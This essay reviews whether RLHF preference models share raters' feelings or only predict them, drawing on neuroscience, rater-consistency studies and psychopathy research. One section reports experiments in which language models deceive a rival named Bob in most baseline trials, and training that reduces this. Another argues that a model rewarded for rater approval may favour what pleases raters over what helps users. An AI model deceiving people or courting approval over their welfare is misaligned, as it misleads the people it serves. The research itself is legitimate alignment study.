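Byrnes's correction assumes that learning never stops. A preference model stops learning when its training ends, so any spillover that the comparisons never tested would remain. The policy is closer to the agents Byrnes has in mind because it is rewarded for its own outputs. If the policy started with some concern for users, further training would weaken that concern wherever acting on it lowered the score.

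### Wanting others to do well and wanting their approval

If spillover fades, lasting concern for other people requires a reward that depends on how they are doing. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, attributes this reward to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its effects depend on whether one sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about oneself:

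| | The other person is not thinking about oneself | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to like and credit oneself |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Byrnes has to explain why the brain unlearns a liking for Ahmed's meals but not these desires. He proposes that some generalisation happens before the reward signal and some after it. If a brain punished only the sight of a large spider, someone who closed their eyes would feel better and would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. But if the circuit that issues the punishment also reacts to the thought of a spider nearby, the punishment still occurs when their eyes are closed, and the predictor has no error to correct. In the same way, believing that a distant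 friend is suffering can be unpleasant every time, so the wish to help persists. Millidge similarly suggests that the brain issues real rewards for empathic reactions, but Byrnes proposes a specific mechanism. Researchers have not yet confirmed that the circuit exists.

Sympathy reward does not always lead people to help. Someone upset by a friend's suffering can end their own displeasure by relieving the suffering or by looking away. Byrnes thinks approval reward is part of why people often help anyway, because they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. Sympathy can also be misdirected, as when someone wants a friend to have what they, rather than the friend, would enjoy.

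The distinction matters for RLHF because a rater's verdict records approval, and the user's welfare counts only if the rater notices and rewards it. Suppose the checklist would help the bereaved woman more, but the rater winces at it and chooses the condolences. A system with sympathy for the user would write the checklist, while one that wanted the rater's regard would write the condolences, which the training data label as correct. This comparison is also an inference, and RLHF resembles approval reward only partly. In Byrnes's account, people care what others think of them, whereas a preference model can score a reply without representing anyone as its author.

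### Predicting people by simulating them

Shared responses might also arise from prediction itself. Simulation theory, which the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed in 1986, holds that people predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place and using their own decision-making, without needing a separate theory of how minds work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay used this idea to defend the view that empathy arises by default. The commenter argued that the brain is already very good at simulating one human, so reusing that ability for others is efficient, and that the simulation sets off some of the same feelings.

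Byrnes agrees that people simulate others by default, but doesn't agree that this makes them care about others. Someone working out how to pick up tofu may think of how they pick up feta without coming to like tofu. Another commenter described coming from behind to win a strategy game, imagining the opponent's dismay and chuckling with glee. The player may have simulated the opponent's feeling accurately, but felt the opposite.

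Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a small artificial system that predicts another agent by using its own machinery. The system started with the weights of an agent that had learned to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid. It then observed a different agent, which had learned to go to the lower-left edge, and a decoy that moved at random. It had to model what it observed as the behaviour of an agent built like itself. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the observed agent performed almost as well as the agent itself. To do this, it had to keep what it had learned about the effects of actions while changing the values it assigned to places on the grid.

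The system therefore modelled a different goal from the one its original weights served. Kuhn and colleagues describe the task as purely epistemic and leave combining the two agents' policies to future work. They compared the system only with a random walk and the observed agent, so the result does not show how much the borrowed weights helped.

Some tests for sharing would give misleading results if a preference model worked by simulation, using its own evaluative machinery to estimate what a rater feels. If told that the rater finds sympathy from software grating, the model would adjust the simulation and switch to the checklist, as an inferring model does. But suppressing its evaluative machinery would destroy its ranking, as it would in a sharing model, so an experimenter who ran only this test could wrongly conclude that the model shared the rater's response.

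### Matching as a learned association

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, argues that people learn to match each other's feelings. She distinguishes an automatic reaction, in which a person comes to share another's feeling, from slower processes that interpret it. In her account, the automatic reaction consists of associations between how an emotion looks or sounds and how it feels. A crying baby hears its own cries while feeling distress, and comes to associate the two. Babies cannot see their own faces, so they need other people to help them link facial expressions to feelings, and caregivers do this by imitating them. In one study Heyes cites, infants and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the caregiver was imitating the infant.

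Several findings fit this account. Rats that see another rat receive a shock freeze only if they have been shocked themselves. Newborns cry more on hearing other newborns than on hearing older babies, whose cries sound less like their own. It is not obvious why an inherited instinct for empathy would produce that difference. In a 1982 experiment, Englis and colleagues repeatedly gave participants an experience opposite to the emotion they saw in another person, such as pleasure when the other person showed distress. After 16 trials, the participants' facial and bodily reactions showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or even envy and sadism.

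Those results support Byrnes's claim that experience can quickly undo matching. But Heyes can explain why it usually lasts without a special circuit, because people keep feeling the same things at the same time, as fans do at a football match. She accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, but finds no evidence that they produce the matching itself. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she also disputes that people inherit specialised mechanisms for following social rules. Byrnes attributes rule-following largely to the same innate circuit as compassion.

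Heyes can also explain why empathy is strongest towards familiar and similar individuals. Animals share more emotional moments with their companions, and similar individuals make sounds and movements more like the animal's own. The pattern that Millidge cites in favour of spillover is therefore consistent with both theories.

Learned matching requires an inner state to occur together with an outward sign of the same emotion. Heyes describes robots whose developers supplied both. A person imitated each robot's facial expressions, and the robot associated what it saw with its current internal state. It later responded to smiles and frowns with matching states. Preference-model training pairs text with verdicts and supplies no such inner state, so Heyes's account gives little reason to expect matching to develop in a preference model.

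### Training self and other to overlap

Developers could also train for overlap directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model planned to steal an item and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights to make its activations at one layer more similar for the two prompts.

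In the main test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where to look, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Two other scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, tested whether the effect carried over. Before training, all three models deceived Bob in almost every trial of those two scenarios.

| Model | Main test, before | Main test, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
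|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Simply asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training had little effect on a general test of ability: Mistral's score did not change, and the larger models' scores fell by about 5%. The baseline seems sensitive to the details of the experiment, because a workshop version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model.

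The drop in deception is large, but it doesn't show that the models came to care about Bob. A model asked to suggest a room to itself would name the one with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob in the main test. The model could therefore give the honest answer by copying its response from one prompt to the other. The larger models' transfer to other scenarios makes simple memorisation unlikely, but honesty there also means telling a rival where to find something the model wants for itself, so the same copying could explain it.

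Copying would fail when the two parties should get different things. A person who asks for coffee does not want the AI to get coffee for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time. But a model could pass this test of Bob's beliefs and still confuse what Bob wants with what it wants. Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other.

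Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent to a false goal. When they added a loss for self–other overlap, the trained agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the deceptive reward remained. The overlap loss made the network's activations similar whether or not the other agent was in view. An agent trained this way might stop luring the other agent because it had learned to ignore that agent.

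## How far raters' choices follow their feelings

Training can teach a preference model about raters' feelings, or preserve a matching response in the model, only if those feelings affect the labels. A rater who picks the gentler of two replies may find it moving, but may also be guessing what the user would want, following a written rule, or just clicking to reach the next item.

### Whose reaction a label records

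Suppose the woman who has to clear her mother's flat could receive any of three replies. Reply A offers condolences and tells her that the wardrobe can wait. Reply B is the checklist. Reply C gives the number of a bereavement helpline and little else. The rater finds A touching but guesses that the woman would be most relieved to receive B, because she has to be out by the end of the month. The developer's guidelines require replies to people in distress to mention a source of support, and only C does. The rater's reaction, the guess about the user and the guidelines each favour a different reply, and the recorded choice does not show which the rater followed.

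Projects differ in what they ask raters to do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of comparisons, relied partly on written rules. Raters had to penalise replies in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. The project collected three to five ratings of each pair and kept the three that agreed most, so an unusual reaction could be left out of the data. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked six annotators to compare answers to coding prompts on behalf of a described user. They had to ignore correctness and judge which answer served that person better, so each label is a guess about what suits someone else.

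In the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies to their own messages from 1 to 100. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked outsiders to rate a sample of these replies. The outsiders' average rating for written replies was within half a point of the users' average. That suggests outsiders are not harsher or kinder overall, but they could still misjudge individual users, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

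A user's reaction may also depend partly on things outside the text. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants' ratings of an AI's empathy depended on whether they had chosen to talk to an AI. Yet a language model that coded the AI's replies found no significant difference in how much empathy they contained. Someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the user had chosen the AI.

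Raters' preferences may also depend partly on what they think the AI system in training can do, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. A rater might reject an ambitious plan they like because they doubt the system could carry it out.

### Answers without a settled preference

Sometimes a rater has no reaction to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers given by people who have no opinion, which they have studied since the 1960s. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

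Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a range from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values, to genuine preferences, which can be more or less settled. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, fall in between and carry some information. Separately, a response can be a measurement artifact, for instance because the rater misread the task.

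A genuine preference should stay the same when irrelevant details change. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose checking whether a rater answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, when it is reworded but means the same thing, when the options are reordered, and when different items raise the same issue. They checked repeated items in PRISM and reworded items in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

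Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, reply and model were identical in 44 of the 136. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

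The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 cases, which were all inconsistent to begin with, and not to PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification also depends partly on content. An unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, the same person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of these cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing.

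Inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In the paper's abstract, the 13 points are the effect of filtering on the average rating, but in the detailed results they are the gap between two halves of the raters. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points. Part of the correlation may also come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

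Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better preference models. They also concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete replies can be easier than answering an abstract question. Both their datasets use rating scales, so the rates of inconsistency may not apply to pairwise choices. But they list emotional support among the tasks where preferences are likely to be unstable, along with political neutrality and controversial advice.

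Consistency is also different from feeling. A rater who mechanically applies a rule against numbered lists would pass all four checks without feeling anything about the lists, and a rater whose reaction to condolences varies from day to day would fail the first check even though the reaction is real.

### Reasons given after the fact

Asking raters to explain their choices may not solve this problem, because people can sincerely explain choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI replies and justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the one the participant had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant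 praised its "specific and accurate information".

The swaps came after the choices, so they do not show that the choices were arbitrary. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally picked, which suggests they retained something of their first reaction. But the result makes written justifications, like those in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, weak evidence of what raters felt.

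Wu also examined what preference models learn when labels carry less information. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced a model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would probably not notice. Flipping half the labels removed all information about which reply was better, but the model's scores were still not random. Their correlation with reply length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact. A preference model may therefore rely more on length when raters have no real preference between replies.

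### A mood that raters share

Random inconsistency averages out with enough raters, but a shift in one direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and distress could cause such a shift. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate it unconditionally and put off practical suggestions. They call the change in the rater's condition a rater state shift.

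Let p₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater chooses reply A, f the share of labels that come from affected raters, and δ the change in those raters' chance of choosing A. The average rate is then

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from affected raters and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, A's share of choices in an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only brings the measured share closer to 53%. A preference model that fits this share scores A higher by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. The difference is small, but it could recur in every pair where one reply is more validating.

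Averaging over raters doesn't remove the shift, even if they work independently. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also make correlated choices, which leaves the shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

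This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it is true of preference raters. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety. The values of f and δ are only illustrations. They make five predictions that could count against the idea:

- A rater's preference for unconditional validation should increase with cumulative exposure to distressing content.
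- The predicted style should be strongest in models' replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should offer distressed users more validation relative to practical suggestions.
- On prompts that could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, affected models should lean towards support.

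Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. A company could produce the patterns the other four predict by deliberately making its model warm towards distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore say that attributing these patterns to raters' states would require data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

If the hypothesis is right, the labels reflect feelings caused by the rater's job rather than by the replies. A preference model would then learn to score highly the replies that comfort a person under strain, and would apply the same standard to users who may want something else. Ordinary quality checks might miss this. *It's Up to Interpretation* used language models as annotators and put them in different affective states. The models' preferences diverged, and standard measures of agreement could not distinguish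 this divergence from random noise. Because the annotators were simulated, the result shows a weakness in the measures but gives little evidence of how much people's moods affect their choices.

### How raters read and how long they take

Researchers can also record what raters do before they choose. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early data, so people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each comparison. They reread a section in 54% of trials. In 38% of trials they reread the reply they went on to choose, and in 25% they reread the one they rejected. Among those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen reply last, as if to confirm the decision.

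Many people decided before reading everything. They skipped more words towards the ends of replies, especially rejected ones. A rater who dislikes the opening of a reply and stops there still judges the whole reply, even though the unread ending could not have affected them. A preference model processes all of the text, so it may attribute that judgment to words the rater never saw.

Agreement between raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and went back and forth between the two replies more often. Raters who agreed reread more overall. Mouse movements can therefore help separate hesitation from careful checking, but they do not show whether a rater lingered over a sentence because it was moving, confusing or against the rules.

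Response times may show how strong a preference is. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology. Evidence for A or B accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, b, in favour of one of them. Its average rate of accumulation, v, is the difference between the values that the rater places on A and B. This gives

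$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv) \qquad\qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry rule again. Suppose one rater has v = 1 and b = 1, and another has v = 2 and b = 0.5. Both choose A 88% of the time, although the second rater's preference is twice as strong. But the second rater decides four times as fast, taking 0.19 on average in the model's units, compared with 0.76 for the first. Response times can thus distinguish a rater who has a strong preference and decides hastily from one who has a mild preference and decides carefully.

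Response times can also help when a dataset pools many anonymous raters. Echenique and colleagues proved that if all raters share the same threshold, their average strength of preference can be determined from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. This holds even if each person makes only one choice. Their test with human data used decisions about receiving money at different times. They note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

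Some people respond more slowly than others, and some texts are harder to read. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore rank decisions by speed only within comparable groups, such as decisions by the same rater. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. They did not test it on people's response times for AI replies.

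Even ideal timing data would measure only how strong a preference is, not where it comes from. A rater can reject a reply instantly because it is hurtful, or because it is in French and the guidelines require English.

### The same words, read and heard

If raters judged only the words of a reply, it should not matter whether they read or heard them. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of replies from PRISM. One group read the replies, and another heard them in a computer-generated voice. About nine people in each group rated each reply. The two groups gave the same reply the higher average rating in 53 of the 100 pairs, close to the 50 expected by chance.

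Some of the mismatch is noise, since even an average of nine raters is imprecise and the 100 prompts include near-ties. The two groups agreed more often when the ratings were further apart. But noise doesn't explain all of it, because a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of hearing the replies vary by prompt.

The groups also gave different reasons. Listeners' written explanations more often contained "user" and "help", while readers' more often contained "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listening may encourage people to ask whether a reply helps the person, and reading to analyse its content. Context could matter too, since the preferred reply changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of those that stood alone.

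Length affected listeners less, perhaps because they could not skim a reply or see at a glance how long it was. These results make it risky to treat a text label as a record of how people feel about a message. Raters chose the label while reading in a particular interface, and a preference model trained on it may not predict how the same message would affect someone who hears it.

### What the choices reward

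In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features of replies that predict raters' choices in seven datasets, without deciding in advance what those features would be. They converted each pair of replies into a list of numbers representing the difference in meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features, to learn 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for any pair. A language model described each feature in words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

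| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17% |
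| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Reddit users favoured encouragement over guidance, while Community Alignment's raters favoured practical steps. Jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets trains one score on the reactions of people who wanted different things or were responding in different settings.

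The figure for sustainability shows how easily a choice can be mistaken for a feeling. Raters seem to have disliked digressions about sustainability rather than environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, and 75% of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A preference model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, and would then mark down replies to people who had asked about it.

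On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.67 on average at predicting choices, and a preference model trained on the same data scored 0.77. A few describable features per pair therefore provide about two-thirds of the preference model's advantage over guessing. This suggests that a phrase-matching model could do well, but it does not show that raters' feelings are unimportant. Encouragement may win on Reddit because readers find it comforting, and the feature would then predict the choice through that feeling. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them.

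They also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written. In 60% of cases, at least one active feature matched the rater's explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The match supports the descriptions of the features, but it is weaker evidence about why the raters chose as they did, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they had not made.

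### Recording feelings beside choices

The most direct way to find out whether choices follow feelings would be to record both for each reply, but none of the preference datasets described here appears to do so. When de Langis and colleagues asked people why they had chosen a reply, the options were that it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful, or "other". *EmoPrefer* (2025) presents itself as the first multimodal preference dataset centred on human emotions, but its raters watched videos and picked the better of two descriptions of the emotion, so their choices were judgements of how well a description fit someone else's feelings.

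Researchers could build a more informative dataset by asking raters how each reply made them feel, how they expected the user to feel and which reply the guidelines favoured. Most pairs would reveal little, because the three answers would usually agree. Pairs where the answers conflict, like the condolences and the checklist, would show which answer raters' choices tend to follow. Since answering questions about feelings might change people's choices, the researchers would need a second group to make the same comparisons without the questions. They could also compare the self-reports with brain or body signals, which other researchers have used as training data.

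## People who predict moral judgements without sharing the feeling

Psychologists have tested whether people can make the same moral judgements as others without sharing their feelings. Many of these studies concern people with psychopathic traits, which include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. If someone who feels little for victims gives the same moral verdicts as everyone else, matching those verdicts does not require sharing the feeling behind them. The same question applies to preference models, but psychologists have had decades to find the flaws in their tests.

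### What a judge without feeling could do

Moral sentimentalism is the view that emotions and desires play a leading role in morality. For David Hume, moral approval comes from, and may consist of, a special kind of pleasure in contemplating someone's character. We get that pleasure through sympathy, by which Hume meant sharing another person's feeling. When we notice the effects of a passion in someone's voice and gestures, we form an idea of the passion so lively that it turns into the passion itself. A generous person pleases the people around them, and we share some of those people's pleasure. We sympathise most with those close to us, so we correct for this by considering how someone's character affects the people around them, whoever they are.

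In Adam Smith's account, we first imagine ourselves in the other person's position, much as in simulation theory. Approval, for Smith, is the pleasant feeling of noticing that our own reaction matches theirs. Moral approval also requires that an impartial spectator would share the reaction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes the claim that emotions explain our moral judgements from the claim that the judgements consist at least partly of emotions. An experiment can test the first claim, which implies that a judge who feels nothing should give unusual verdicts unless the judge has some other way of reaching normal ones. Normal verdicts from such a judge would not disprove the second claim, because the judge might only be reporting what other people consider wrong.

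In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of emotions, but denies that they require empathy. Someone who receives help feels gratitude, while an onlooker who approves of the helper feels admiration. A robbery victim may feel vulnerable, while the onlooker feels angry with the robber. An onlooker can also be angry on behalf of someone who has not yet noticed being pickpocketed. For Prinz, someone without empathy could still make real moral judgements if they felt anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, but someone without any emotions could not.

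Prinz's distinction also applies to the example of the grieving user. The rater's aversion to the checklist is a different feeling from the user's grief, so a preference model could share the aversion without any state that matches the grief.

The distinction also makes psychopathy harder to interpret, because psychopaths feel unusually little fear and sadness as well as lacking empathy. Prinz argues that children learn to feel bad about harming others partly because punishment frightens, saddens or shames them, and that this can work without empathy for the victim. If psychopaths fail to learn moral rules, their low levels of fear and sadness may explain it better than their lack of empathy.

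### Moral and conventional wrongs

The evidence that they fail comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, an experimenter tells a child about a transgression, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the people in charge had no rule against it, whether it would be wrong elsewhere or at another time, and why.

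Most children respond differently to the two kinds of transgression by age four. They say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even without a rule, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule or custom forbids it.

In 1995, James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, cited the result as evidence that emotional deficits cause "moral blindness". He also quoted the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's remark that psychopaths "say the words, but they cannot understand".

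A lack of feeling does not obviously explain these errors, because they went in opposite directions. Adult psychopaths tended to judge most of the acts forbidden, while young offenders with psychopathic traits tended to judge most of them permissible. The adults may have condemned so many because they wanted to seem reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) made this strategy harder to use in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced choice, telling them that exactly half of the acts were moral transgressions and half were conventional. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did.

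In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that the instruction also made the task easier. Someone who could only rank the acts by how harshly people punish them could do well by labelling the most harshly punished half "moral". Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, which Levy finds unsurprising, since intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use words. The emotional-deficit component of psychopathy did predict worse performance. Levy suggests that participants had to rely on their own judgement when intelligence wasn't enough, and that their emotional deficits then interfered.

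Accuracy tests for preference models make the task easier in a similar way. Exactly one output in each pair counts as correct, so a model only has to rank the two.

### Verdicts on dilemmas

Psychologists have also used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person saves several others. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the diversion more acceptable than the push, although both kill one person and save five. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe the common explanation that people do not want to inflict direct physical harm. If so, people with weaker emotional reactions should be more willing to push.

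Cima and colleagues (2010) tested this in the Netherlands with 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered seven dilemmas about impersonal harm, like the diversion, and 14 about personal harm, like the push. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Yet all three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and they did not differ significantly in how often they accepted either. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

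The experiment was too small to show that the groups judged alike. With groups of 14 and 35, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but would usually miss a difference half that size.

People can reach similar moral verdicts through different processes. In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Glenn and colleagues, psychopathic participants judged dilemmas much as others did, but showed less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and more in a region involved in deliberate reasoning. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a later study of about 250 prisoners in which psychopathic people also showed a distinct pattern of brain activity during moral processing.

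Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants to get a more precise estimate. They also combined a smaller set of studies that asked people which concerns matter to their moral judgements.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Accepting harm to one person to save others | 0.16 |
| Giving less mature reasons for a moral decision | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Both measures, published studies | 0.18 |
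| Both measures, unpublished studies | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |

Across all the dilemma and reasoning studies, the correlation between psychopathy and people's answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in those answers. For dilemmas alone, the correlation was 0.16, which corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Cima and colleagues would probably have missed a difference that small. The true association may be even smaller, because unpublished studies found almost none. The results also varied widely between studies. In addition, the analysis counted a willingness to sacrifice one person as atypical, though many philosophers would defend it.

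Psychopathy was associated with less concern about harm, fairness, purity and authority. The larger correlation for harm might suggest that psychopathic people know the norm against harm but give it less weight, although it was not significantly larger than the others. The questionnaires therefore don't show that a lack of empathy is responsible for the lower concern.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more permissible than other offenders did. Because the person who causes an accident means no harm, the victim's suffering is the main reason to condemn the act. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopaths fail to appreciate what the victim feels. When harm is deliberate, the intention also counts against the act, so someone who ignored the suffering could still condemn it.

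### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

In a later paper, *What's Wrong?* (2014), Aharoni and colleagues argued that the older moral/conventional task did not separate endorsing a norm from knowing that society holds it. An offender who says that hitting a waiter would be fine without a rule against it may be giving a personal opinion while knowing that most people disagree. Another may give the usual answer only because they know what most people think.

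Researchers can distinguish knowing society's moral standards from sharing them by asking about each separately. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits judged a set of dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people misunderstand what society condemns, psychopathy should be related to both kinds of answer in the same way. If they understand society's standards but don't share them, psychopathy should be related mainly to the personal answers. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right.

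People's verdicts may also differ from what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?" Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional deficits, were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Cima and colleagues had asked only "Would you …?", so their conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong depends on what participants said they would do.

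A preference model's score has the same ambiguity: the model may know what raters approve of without approving of it itself. A higher score for the condolences may reflect what the network has learned about raters' choices or an evaluative state of its own, and we can't tell which from how accurately it predicts those choices.

Researchers can ask a person both what society thinks and what that person thinks, but a standard preference model returns only one score for each output. Adding a note about a particular group of raters can test whether the model predicts that group's standards, but a correct prediction would not show whether the network has a response of its own. Researchers also have no direct way to put a "Would you …?" question to a model that only scores text, because answering it requires a network that also generates text.

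### Separate losses of empathy

Studies of psychopathy mostly look for normal judgement with reduced feeling. A double dissociation would also require people who share others' feelings but have difficulty working out what those feelings are. Psychologists call sharing a feeling "affective" or "emotional" empathy, and working out what someone feels "cognitive" empathy.

Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported such a double dissociation in 2009. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had impaired cognitive empathy but relatively normal emotional empathy. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, which lies further to the side, showed the reverse.

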